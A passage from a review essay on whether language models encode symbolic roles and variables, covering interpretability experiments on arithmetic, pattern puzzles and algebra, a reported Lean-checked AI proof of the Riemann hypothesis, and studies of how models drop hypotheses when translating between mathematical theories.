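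McCoy and colleagues do not explain the exception. They say only that a formula may fail to beat the baseline because of "extraneous factors such as noise", and that beating it for some values of n is enough to establish binding. At least three explanations are possible.

- The test may have had too few numbers. The researchers excluded 1, 2 and 3 from the first position, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third, so the formula met only seven of the ten digits in each position. The language tasks used at least 60 nouns.
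- The activations may include partial results. What a number contributes to a product depends on the number it is multiplied by, and a formula with one term per number can't predict this for new combinations.
- GPT-OSS may really have partly separate codes for the same number in different positions.

Repeating the test with numbers up to 99 and leaving out a smaller share of them would help rule out the first explanation. Using only addition problems would weaken the second, because the code for a sum can be closer to the sum of the codes for its terms.

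The exception limits what the successful swaps in arithmetic can show. McCoy and colleagues used a formula fitted to all combinations for those swaps, so the formula could have stored "3 in the first position" and "3 in the second position" as unrelated vectors. The swaps are good evidence that GPT-OSS distinguishes the positions and uses them, but they don't show that the 3 in one position has anything in common with the 3 in the other. Levy and Geva's experiments left a similar question open about a 7 in the tens place and a 7 in the units place. But the evidence of recombination is strong for words and letters.

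### Whether models approximate symbol systems

McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's position among the three on symbols and networks, which is that symbolic descriptions are informative but inexact. They call it limitivism because it holds that networks would become true symbol systems only in some limit. They favour it partly because the edits to GPT-OSS work about 90% of the time, whereas edits to an exact symbol system would always work.

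The failures might also come from the formula. It uses the same roles in every layer, which McCoy and colleagues say may be a flawed assumption. If GPT-OSS followed an exact scheme with slightly different roles, the edits would still sometimes fail. The accuracy of 0.903 is therefore a lower bound on how closely the best formula of this type could describe the model.

Their other argument is based on an unexpected result. They trained a separate network, the decoder, to reproduce a sentence word for word from GPT-OSS's activation at the end of it. The sentences were fairly complicated, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." The decoder got 71% of the sentences exactly right from middle-layer activations and 96% from the formula's output, although it had never trained on the formula's output. They conclude that GPT-OSS's activations contain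 a noisy version of a symbolic structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the formula supplies a clean version.

The small example shows how the formula's output can contain information that the model's activation has lost. The second entries of the two rows are −2 and 1 for 4 − 7, and 2 and −1 for 7 − 4. If noise changed the entries for 4 − 7 to 0.2 and −0.1, a decoder would read the expression as 7 − 4. The formula would still give −2 and 1, but only because the researcher had supplied the right numbers in the right order. McCoy and colleagues say more generally of their method that a successful formula may hold more information than the model does.

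The decoder's improvement is still evidence of structure, since the formula could not have helped if the decoder had been relying on something else. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the activation is noise. The formula keeps only what the words and their positions predict, and the remainder interferes with a decoder that only has to repeat the sentence. GPT-OSS has to predict what comes next, and may use the remainder for that. The remainder can be large. On simple subject-verb-object sentences, Zhang and McCoy found that a formula of the same kind accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models. It accounted for more than 90% in models built to summarise a text in one vector.

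McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations from exact symbols may be useful, for example by letting a model combine strict rules with statistical judgements. They leave open whether the relevant limit involves more training, larger networks, less noise or something else. They did not test whether the remainder shrinks as one of these factors changes, which evidence for a limit would have to show. They also note, citing Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, that symbolic structure might emerge only when symbolic systems produced the training data.

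### The structure of an input and the structure of a concept

In all these experiments, the fillers are items in the prompt, such as the numbers in a calculation, the letters in a list or the words in a sentence. To solve −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS has to keep track of which number is where. The formula describes how it stores something it has just read, but most of the structure of a stored concept is missing from the prompt. For example, the concept of irrationality involves integers, fractions and a negated claim that a fraction exists, and none of these appear in the sentence "√2 is irrational".

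For that sentence, the formula would include a filler for "irrational" in the predicate role, and that filler would be a single vector with no parts specified. A model could bind the word to its role perfectly even if the vector encoded only that "irrational" tends to occur near roots and π. Similarly, the formula might show that a model reading "a² + b² = c²" distinguishes c from a and b, but not that the model represents c as the hypotenuse, or that it would write a different equation if the hypotenuse were labelled a.

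Tensor product representations can in principle describe such concepts, because a filler can itself be a structure with roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues mention this but use only fillers without parts. If a model stored definitions as nested structures, the vector for "group" might combine "monoid" in the role of starting structure with "inverses" in the role of added requirement.

Zhang and McCoy show that in a tensor product representation, the same change of filler in the same role always adds the same vector, whatever the other parts are. For example, changing 4 − 7 to 5 − 7 adds the same vector as changing 4 − 2 to 5 − 2. If models store definitions this way, the change from "monoid" to "group" should resemble the change from "ring" to "division ring", since both add inverses. But Gangloff found almost no resemblance between changes of this kind. So if the models do store these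 definitions as tensor products, either "inverses" has a different role in each definition or averaging over long passages hides the pattern.

A more direct experiment would fit the formula to activations at the names themselves, using the parts of each definition as fillers and leaving out some combinations of starting structure and requirement. If the formula then predicted the activation at "division ring" from "ring" and "inverses", a pair left out of the fit, that activation would encode some of the structure of the definition.

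## When models learn variables and when they learn word habits

GPT-OSS seems to treat positions in a sentence as variables, or placeholders that different words can fill. McCoy and colleagues examined it after it had finished training, so their experiments can't show why it learned to do this. Experiments that train small models from scratch are more informative, and they also show that a model can be just as accurate by learning which words usually go in which positions instead of using a variable.

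### Completing a pattern of arbitrary tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models puzzles such as "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe" and asked for the next token. Both complete triples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". In puzzles that follow ABB, the answer after the same last pair would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no two triples in a puzzle share one, so knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of the puzzles. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that infants learn abstract rules.

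Yang and colleagues attribute this success to three groups of attention heads, which copy information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot products of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses them to determine a weight for each token. The head's output is the weighted average of those tokens' values. Queries and keys therefore control which tokens the information comes from, while values control what information the head passes on.

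Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, label the third token of each triple A or B, depending on which earlier token it matches. Suppose a token's value contains only its place in the triple, (1, 0) for the first token and (0, 1) for the second. At the end of "iac ilege iac", a head that attends to matching tokens might give the first token a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, so its output, which serves as the label, is (0.9, 0.1). The output is the same for "ptest yi ptest", which has different tokens, while an ABB triple gives (0.1, 0.9).

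Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the puzzle. They attend to the third token of each complete triple and pick up the missing token's label. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use this label to find the right token in the unfinished triple and copy it. On this account, the model finds the label "A" before the token "ks". Programmers call this indirection, because the label points to where the content is stored.

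### Separating the role from the token

To test whether the heads carry roles or tokens, Yang and colleagues patched activations between two prompts with the same answer:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |

The complete triples end in the same tokens in both prompts, "iac" and "ptest". If the activations at those tokens contain only the tokens' identity, patching them from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer at "ks". If they contain the role, the patch should turn A into B and change the answer to the second token of the last pair, "ixe".

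Patching early heads at the ends of the triples or middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt moved the model's scores towards "ixe". For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but the last pair swapped, and the patch carried over the token itself. They measured how far the scores for the two answers moved rather than how often the answer changed.

The model also depends on these heads. As the researchers switched off more heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control experiments, they had to switch off almost all the model's heads to get the same result. A linear probe trained to read the role from the abstraction heads was 98.6% accurate on puzzles made from entirely different tokens, and one trained on the induction heads was 98.1% accurate. These results pass the test of recombination for roles and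 tokens, although each probe only had to distinguish two roles.

The labels aren't perfectly abstract. Similarities among the abstraction heads' outputs correlated mostly with the roles (0.56), but also with the tokens (0.24). In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements "an approximate version" of the three steps, which is close to Smolensky's position.

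They found all three groups of heads in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Four GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the puzzles, had few or no abstraction heads. Wessel's follow-up, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, suggests that the circuit exists before a model can use it well. Wessel detected the three stages even in prompts with too few examples for high accuracy, and the effect of individual heads increased up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

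The same three stages appeared in Llama 3.1 70B for two harder tasks, analogies between letter strings and analogies between words, but the individual heads mostly differed. A head's importance as an abstraction head for word analogies was nearly unrelated to its importance for the ABA puzzles (a correlation of 0.08). Even within word analogies, the induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). Llama therefore seems to use the same method with different heads, rather than one general mechanism for variables. This differs from what Feucht and colleagues found for addition, where the same 28 neurons were used for sums, months, weekdays and hours.

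### The same accuracy with and without a rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on similar puzzles to find out what makes them learn roles. Most of the models were transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each puzzle had a complete triple and an unfinished one, such as "13 49 13, 7 22", where the numbers stand for arbitrary tokens and the answer is 7.

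Their main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA puzzles, and again over 1,000 ABB puzzles built from the same tokens. In a new ABA puzzle, they then replaced the activation z at that token with

z − m_ABA + m_ABB,

where m_ABA and m_ABB are the two averages. They did this in every layer at once, and made the opposite change in ABB puzzles. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires, which is 22 in the example.

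| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Number of training puzzles | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |

The last row is the least surprising, because models trained on 200 puzzles failed on new ones. In the first row, every model had nearly perfect accuracy on new puzzles of the familiar kind, whether its flip rate was 98% or near zero. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the models had learned the same thing.

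The third row changes the length of the puzzles as well as the number of rules, because its ten rules are patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCCC. Flip rates are also hard to compare between rows. With two rules, 100 tokens and no ties between tokens and roles, the third row has a flip rate of 5%, while the models in the first row, apparently also trained with 100 tokens, reached 98%. Li and Webb don't explain the difference, so the trend within each row is better evidence than the size of any one flip rate.

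A low flip rate could also have other causes. The intervention changes only the third token, so a model that compares the tokens elsewhere could follow the rule and still not flip. A behavioural test is also needed.

### Reversing the roles

If tokens 1 to 50 appear only as A during training, and tokens 51 to 100 only as B, a model can solve the puzzle "12 73 12, 30 88" without using the fact that 12 occurs twice. It can learn that whenever the third token is from 1 to 50, the answer is the first token of the last pair, here 30.

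The reversed-role test swaps the two sets of tokens, so the rule and the habit, which always agreed during training, give different answers. In "73 12 73, 88 30", the pattern is still ABA, so the rule gives the correct answer, 88. But 73 is a B token, so the habit gives the second token of the pair, 30.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models passed the test when no token had a fixed role in training and failed it when every token did. With a larger vocabulary, they passed regardless of how many tokens had a fixed role. Learning a habit for every token is presumably harder when there are many tokens, while comparing two tokens takes the same effort whatever they are.

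Failing this test is good evidence that a model has learned a habit. Passing is weaker evidence of a rule, because the model could have learned a different habit, answering with whichever token of the last pair belongs to the same set as the third token. In "73 12 73, 88 30", both 73 and 88 are B tokens, so this habit gives the right answer. Solving puzzles in which both tokens of the last pair come from the same set would rule it out.

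Li and Webb measured the flip rates in the table's first row on reversed puzzles too. A model that can't solve these puzzles may fail to flip for that reason alone, so the two results are not fully independent.

A model can also change its method during training. With 50 tokens, the standard model reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller, two-layer model had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that this smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

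A model can, however, learn variables and still keep its word habits. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) followed a transformer as it learned to trace variables through short programs. The model first learned rules of thumb about particular lines, then built a general mechanism on top of them, and it kept using the early rules through the end of training.

### Networks without attention

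Attention seems well suited to variables because it compares tokens directly and uses queries and keys to select where information comes from, with separate values for what is moved. Li and Webb removed these features one at a time. A transformer with identical queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%, and one that replaced the dot product with a small learned network averaged about 90%.

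They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a network with no attention that receives the whole puzzle as one long list of numbers. With 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. As with the transformer, its flip rate was lower when more tokens had a fixed role. The transformer needed about half as many training steps, so attention made learning faster but wasn't necessary.

The flip rate is less specific in this network because the network has no separate activation for the third token. The researchers instead added the difference between the averages to its entire state. The result shows that the network computes which rule applies in a form that carries over to new tokens. How it does so is still unknown, as Li and Webb acknowledge. Their transformers did not reproduce the full circuit found in large language models either. They developed abstraction heads, but applied the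 rule by gradually rotating the activation at the last token instead of using induction and retrieval heads.

### Algebra with letters that change meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues extended this approach to mathematics in *In-Context Algebra* (2025). They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts about groups, such as "dc = c", and had them predict the result of the next product. The symbols stood for different elements in each sequence, so a model had to work out what d meant from the other facts in that sequence.

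The main model became nearly perfect even on products that it couldn't copy from an earlier fact, and on groups with eight elements that were missing from its training. Todd and colleagues didn't find the circles that networks develop when each number has its own token. They found methods that work for any assignment of symbols:

- To find kc, one attention head looks for an earlier "kc" or, failing that, "ck", and promotes the answer given there.
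- If "dc = c" has appeared, d must be the identity. The model promotes both symbols in a question such as "dp", then suppresses d, which leaves p.
- If "xb = g" has appeared, xy can't also be g unless y is b. The model keeps track of which symbols belong to the group and eliminates answers in this way.

These methods correspond to properties that define algebraic structures, but the model doesn't apply the definitions exactly. More than 97% of the time, the copying head promotes the answer from the fact it attends to, even when the group isn't abelian and that answer is wrong. A model that fully represented commutativity could use this shortcut for the integers modulo 6 but would not use it for S₃. The model also solved only 60% of the questions designed to require associativity.

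The experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for Gangloff's truth direction, in which meaningless symbols replace the elements of two groups. Recall of facts about named objects can't explain the results. But these transformers were trained only on this task, and they computed products rather than judging whether a group is abelian. A language model trained on many textbooks could still rely on recall.

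### Variables in ordinary mathematics

Mathematical writing often uses the same letter for the same role. The hypotenuse is usually c, a radius r and a height h. A model could therefore learn habits about letters that work on almost every problem, as Li and Webb's models did with their tokens.

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. In one problem, they renamed the volume "surfacearea". Misleading names like this lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.5% to 49.5% for o3, both 2025 models. Overall, the 18 models failed on 36% of the problems they had solved in original form when the new names were misleading, and on 30% even when the names were helpful, such as "radius". Much of the loss therefore probably comes from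 variation between attempts or from the renaming itself, with the misleading meanings adding only a few percentage points.

These models don't depend on letters the way Li and Webb's most biased models depended on tokens. But they can write out their reasoning, so they may recover from a misleading name by restating the problem. The scores don't show whether their activations contain a variable.

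Even a clear case of a variable in the ABA puzzles is much simpler than a variable in a definition. In the puzzles, the role has two possible values, and the model only has to copy its filler from the prompt. In a² + b² = c², the model has to calculate with the fillers. In the definition of an irrational number, p and q have no particular fillers, because the definition says that the number doesn't equal p/q for any integers p and q.

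The flip rate, like a concept vector, is based on a difference between mean activations, so the same doubts about what steering can establish apply to it. It is a stricter test than most steering because the size of the change is fixed in advance, the tokens are new, and only one exact answer counts. A high flip rate shows that the model has a reusable signal for "copy the first" or "copy the second", but that signal needn't be part of any larger structure.

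One could apply Li and Webb's method directly to the Pythagorean relation by training several models on right-triangle problems, varying the share in which c is the hypotenuse from a third to all, and then testing them on triangles whose hypotenuse is a. If the results for tokens carry over, all the models should do equally well on familiar problems, but those trained only with c as the hypotenuse should be the most likely to fail when the letters change. Using many different letters in training should reduce these failures, even if each letter keeps its usual role.

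## What mathematical performance shows about internal form

The models that prove new theorems are far larger than the ones Li and Webb trained, and outsiders usually can't examine their activations. An alternative is to infer from their achievements that they represent mathematical concepts as structured objects, but this inference assumes that a system couldn't prove hard theorems any other way.

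### The argument from achievement

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof found with the company's model Claude. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer does this checking.

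The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

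No one had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have recalled the proof. Word associations also seem inadequate to explain it, because swapping a condition with a conclusion, or writing "there is" for "for every", barely affects them but usually invalidates a formal proof.

The proof also needed new ideas. Months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge describes such a connection in a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the hypothesis in which functions replace whole numbers. One proof of that version uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. For example,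 (x − 1)² vanishes twice at 1, which differentiating it can reveal. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute. They settled on a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which mimics multiplicity, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

In the terms used for fractions and triangles, multiplicity fills a role in the old proof, and something else fills that role in the new one. It is hard to see how a system that had learned only which words occur near "multiplicity" could make this substitution. Aaronson (2026) made the point with an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 term that dismisses language models as repeaters of text.

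### Structure outside the activations

The argument is convincing when applied to the whole system that produced the proof. But besides Claude, that system included Alpöge, Lean, Mathlib and a lot of written text, and any of these could hold part of the structure.

Mathlib contains nearly two million lines of mathematics, according to Lean's website, and its definitions make every role explicit. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a 2025 report on part of the library, describes how mathematicians added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A model can use these definitions by name without storing their parts, much as a programmer can call a function without knowing how it works. But Mathlib is the new proof's only direct dependency, so Alpöge and Claude had to supply everything else the proof needed.

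The text a model writes can also hold structure. Once a model has written "suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms", it can take each later step by reading the symbols it has written. To do this, it needs to track which symbol is where, as GPT-OSS does with the numbers in a calculation, but its stored concept of irrationality need not have parts. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version of Alpöge's argument runs to about 60,000 pages, so most of it must have been stored in files while Claude worked on any one part.

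A checker can also make an unreliable model look reliable. Suppose a model writes a valid step one time in ten, and a proof needs 100 steps. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 are valid is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a checker rejects every invalid step and allows up to 100 attempts at each, the model has a 99.7% chance of finishing the proof, assuming its attempts are independent. A long proof without errors is therefore weak evidence of how often the model was right.

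But Lean only checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps prove the theorem. Infinitely many steps are valid, and almost all of them are useless for any given theorem, so blind search would fail. Something had to select promising steps, and that selection is the best remaining evidence of structure inside the model.

Alpöge made some of those choices. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the work took months of extensive human guidance. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* also reports that the result seems to have needed an expert's guidance, unlike other recent ones. But guidance can't be the whole explanation. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released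 in October came from a single prompt.

The achievement therefore makes it very unlikely that these models have only word associations. It doesn't show whether the activations represent a concept such as "group" in parts, whether the model reconstructs the concept in its written output when needed, or whether the concept's structure is exact or approximate.

Lean also has no way to compare a theorem with its description in English. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) estimates that for 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the code's main theorem is only a corollary in the paper. Since no checker covers the step between two ways of stating a result, that step may reveal more about the model itself.

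### A hypothesis hidden in a noun

A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by numbers called scalars. The scalars must form a field, such as the fractions, where one can divide by any element except 0. Modules are defined the same way but without this requirement, so they include all vector spaces as well as collections whose scalars are, for example, the integers.

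Mathematicians who write "vector space" don't add that the scalars form a field, because the term already includes it. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this unstated assumption a standing hypothesis. Anyone who restates a result about vector spaces for modules has to state the assumption explicitly, or the new statement covers more cases than the original.

Sometimes the wider statement is false. Every vector space has a basis, a set of elements from which one can build every element as a weighted sum in exactly one way. Changing only the noun gives "every module has a basis". The integers modulo 2 are a counterexample. They consist of 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and they form a module over the integers, where multiplying by n means adding an element to itself n times. A basis would have to contain 1, because 0 can produce only 0. But 0 × 1 and 2 × 1 are both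 0, so there are two ways to build 0, and the module has no basis. The correct translation is "every module over a field has a basis". If the scalars come from the field of integers modulo 2, then 2 and 0 are the same scalar, so these two ways to build 0 are the same.

In other cases, changing the noun leaves the statement true. Suppose P is a linear map from a vector space to itself, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Every element x is then the sum of Px, which P leaves unchanged, and x − Px, which P sends to 0. This argument doesn't use division, so the result also holds for modules, which are more general than vector spaces.

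Wang and colleagues require a translation between theories to be a theory morphism, meaning it must turn the axioms of one theory into theorems of the other. Matching nouns, such as "vector space" with "module", is not enough, because modules don't necessarily have all the properties of vector spaces.

### Translating in both directions

Most of the test statements came from the benchmark in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which contains 270 pairs of equivalent statements from basic graduate mathematics. The two statements in each pair use the language of different subfields. Wang and colleagues selected 90 pairs by a rule fixed in advance. In half of these, one theory is more general than the other, as with vector spaces and modules, probability and measure theory, or sets and categories. They held back another 45 pairs of this kind for replication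 and added 25 pairs that mathematicians had written for the online encyclopedia ProofWiki.

Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu rewrote statements in both directions. Language models then judged whether each rewrite covered the same objects as its source. A judge from a second family gave the same verdicts on 180 rewrites, and a human expert, reading 60 without knowing the judges' verdicts, agreed on nearly all of them. These are the results on the 45 held-back pairs, with all seven models combined:

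| Direction | Same scope | Wider | Narrower | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the general theory | 36.5% | 60.6% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Towards the concrete theory | 70.7% | 0.3% | 28.3% | 0.6% |

Three of the models rewrote the ProofWiki statements, and 93.3% of their rewrites towards the general theory were wider. They carried the hypothesis across in only 3 of 72 cases (4.2%). Wang and colleagues think the format explains part of the difference. These statements begin by introducing their objects, and the models often replaced the whole introduction with its counterpart in the general theory.

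They also tried to correct the problem by telling Claude Opus 5 to state every hypothesis needed to make the rewrite exactly as strong as the source:

| Claude Opus 5 states the hypothesis | Simple request | Told to state every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the general theory, where it is needed | 8 of 37 (21.6%) | 33 of 37 (89.2%) |
| Towards the concrete theory, where the noun includes it | 19 of 37 (51.4%) | 25 of 37 (67.6%) |

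A program counted these cases by searching for set phrases such as "field". It found only about half of the stated hypotheses that an expert reader found, so 21.6% is a lower bound. The instruction helped where the hypothesis was needed, but the model also stated it more often where it was redundant. On pairs of equally general theories, which have no hypothesis to add, the same instruction made the answers about four times as long and filled them with extra conditions.

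Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned which objects in one theory correspond to which in another, but not that a translation must also carry over the hypotheses. They argue that imprecision alone would produce both kinds of error in each direction, whereas the models almost always made only one kind.

### Whether the models lack the constraint

Replacing nouns would produce this pattern, but much of it would also appear under other explanations. A model could narrow a claim while translating it into more general language only by adding a restriction that the source doesn't contain, such as that the scalars are real numbers. When translating into the language of vector spaces, a model has no simple way to state a claim about all modules. The two entries near zero in the table therefore add little to the main finding that models often leave out the hypothesis when it is needed.

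Leaving it out was not clearly a mistake, because the simple request was "Rewrite the source statement in the language of the target framing," which did not require an equivalent statement. In an earlier run with two models, 95% to 99% of the rewrites towards the general theory were true, even though many were more general than their sources. Mathematicians often value a true generalisation more than the original.

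Claude Opus 5 seems sensitive to whether dropping the hypothesis would make the statement false. It preserved the scope in 6 of the 12 cases where it would, but in only 2 of the 33 others. The numbers are small, but they don't fit the claim that the model just replaces nouns and ignores the result. Its output may depend more on whether the statement is true than on its scope, and it may check truth unreliably.

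The model can also supply the missing hypothesis when prompted. Given the simple request, Opus 5 turned "Every vector space admits a basis" into the false statement about modules. When told to state every hypothesis, it specified a field and added the axiom of choice, which the theorem also requires. Wang and colleagues accept that the model has the relevant mathematics, and in an appendix they describe their claim as one about "control of a variable rather than about capability". This claim is much weaker than their subtitle, *What LLMs for Mathematics Do Not Represent*.

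The instruction is also a poor test of whether the model can adjust to the direction of translation. The instruction was to make the setting explicit if the source left it implicit, and writing "let V be a vector space over a field F" is redundant but correct. Repeating a hypothesis is not evidence that the model doesn't know what "vector space" means.

The comparison between models doesn't show whether more capable models will stop wrongly widening statements. Opus 5, the most capable, widened the fewest benchmark statements (46.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 widened the most (73.3%), but the differences among the seven models were not statistically significant. On the ProofWiki statements, Opus 5 widened 92%, about the same as the two other models tested.

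Wang and colleagues did not give the task to people. The 4.2% in their abstract comes from models rewriting what mathematicians had written, so it isn't a human score. They did count how often 27,461 ProofWiki statements mention the hypotheses, and in the more concrete theory of each pair, the rates were 16.6%, 46.7% and 17.1%. Mathematicians therefore usually leave the hypotheses unstated, which fits De Toffoli and Duede's claim in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that ordinary proofs are full of tacit assumptions. But leaving "field" out of a statement about vector spaces is harmless, so these rates don't predict what a mathematician would do when translating it.

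The closest thing to a human comparison is the benchmark's own translations, which Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and people revised. These translations preserved the scope in 74.4% of cases, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same judge. In probability and measure theory, they preserved it in only 43.3%. A fair test would give mathematicians and models the same request, once as it stands and once with the words "and keep it equally general" added.

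Geometry and algebra describe many of the same facts, but the arrows between objects reverse. A map from one space to another turns functions on the second space into functions on the first. In one case study, a model translated a space into a ring of polynomials, then translated that ring into "The ring of polynomial functions on affine n-space", although the chain had begun with the space itself. Wang and colleagues count 22 errors of this kind, all between geometry and algebra, and call this their sharpest evidence that models lack the arrows. But they define the error as ignoring a reversal, and geometry and algebra are the only pair in their study with a reversal, so the error could not have occurred anywhere else. The model's last translation is also a faithful description, in geometric words, of the ring it was given.

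All this evidence is compatible with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a model omits a hypothesis that a lemma needs, Lean rejects the proof and the model can add the missing hypothesis. If the lemma is true without the hypothesis, the more general version still works. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem, so models can evidently keep track of hypotheses over long proofs when Lean checks their work. A system with the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe could therefore still prove hard theorems.

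Looking inside the models would show whether they lack the hypothesis or represent it without using it. Two of the seven, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, have open weights, so researchers can read and change their activations. They could train a probe on descriptions that avoid the words "field" and "vector space" to detect whether a statement's scalars form a field, then apply it just before the model writes "every module". If the probe detected the hypothesis there, the model would have represented it and then left it out. Researchers could also patch in the value for scalars that don't form a field while the model follows the instruction to state every hypothesis, which would test whether that representation controls what the model writes.

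### Grouping by dialect

Ye and colleagues built their benchmark to test text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into one vector, and search engines use the distances between these vectors to find related texts. One of its pairs of texts defines the identity map in set theory, as the function that sends each element to itself, and in category theory, as the arrow that leaves every other arrow unchanged when combined with it. An embedding that captured only the mathematics would put the two definitions close together.

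The embeddings mostly grouped statements by the subfield whose language they used. For each of the 540 statements, Ye and colleagues checked whether the nearest other statement was its equivalent. It was for 25.0% of statements with the best existing model, compared with about 0.2% by chance, so the embeddings do reflect some shared content. The same model placed the equivalent among the nearest 20 in 88.9% of cases. In those cases, the equivalent was closer to the original statement than at least ten of the 29 others that came from the same set of pairs and used the original's subfield language.

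Dialect can affect the distance between two vectors more than content does, even if the vectors encode the content perfectly. Suppose the first number in a vector records the dialect and the second records the content. A statement at (10, 1) is 20 away from its equivalent in another dialect at (−10, 1), but 2 away from an unrelated statement in the same dialect at (10, −1). A search by distance would return the unrelated statement, but a probe could read the content from the second number. Similarly, Gangloff's concept vectors do not show the direction of inclusion, but a probe on the same model's activations can tell true statements of membership from false ones.

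Ye and colleagues then trained two embedding models to give more weight to content. They used about 118,000 statements from Mathlib, each in Lean and in English, and trained the models to place versions of the same statement close together and different statements far apart. One model's success rate rose from 17.0% to 27.2%, and the best existing model's rose from 25.0% to 28.9%. Few of the training pairs had both versions in English, so some of what the models learned about matching Lean to English carried over to matching one mathematical dialect to another. The nearest statement was still the wrong one more than 70% of the time.
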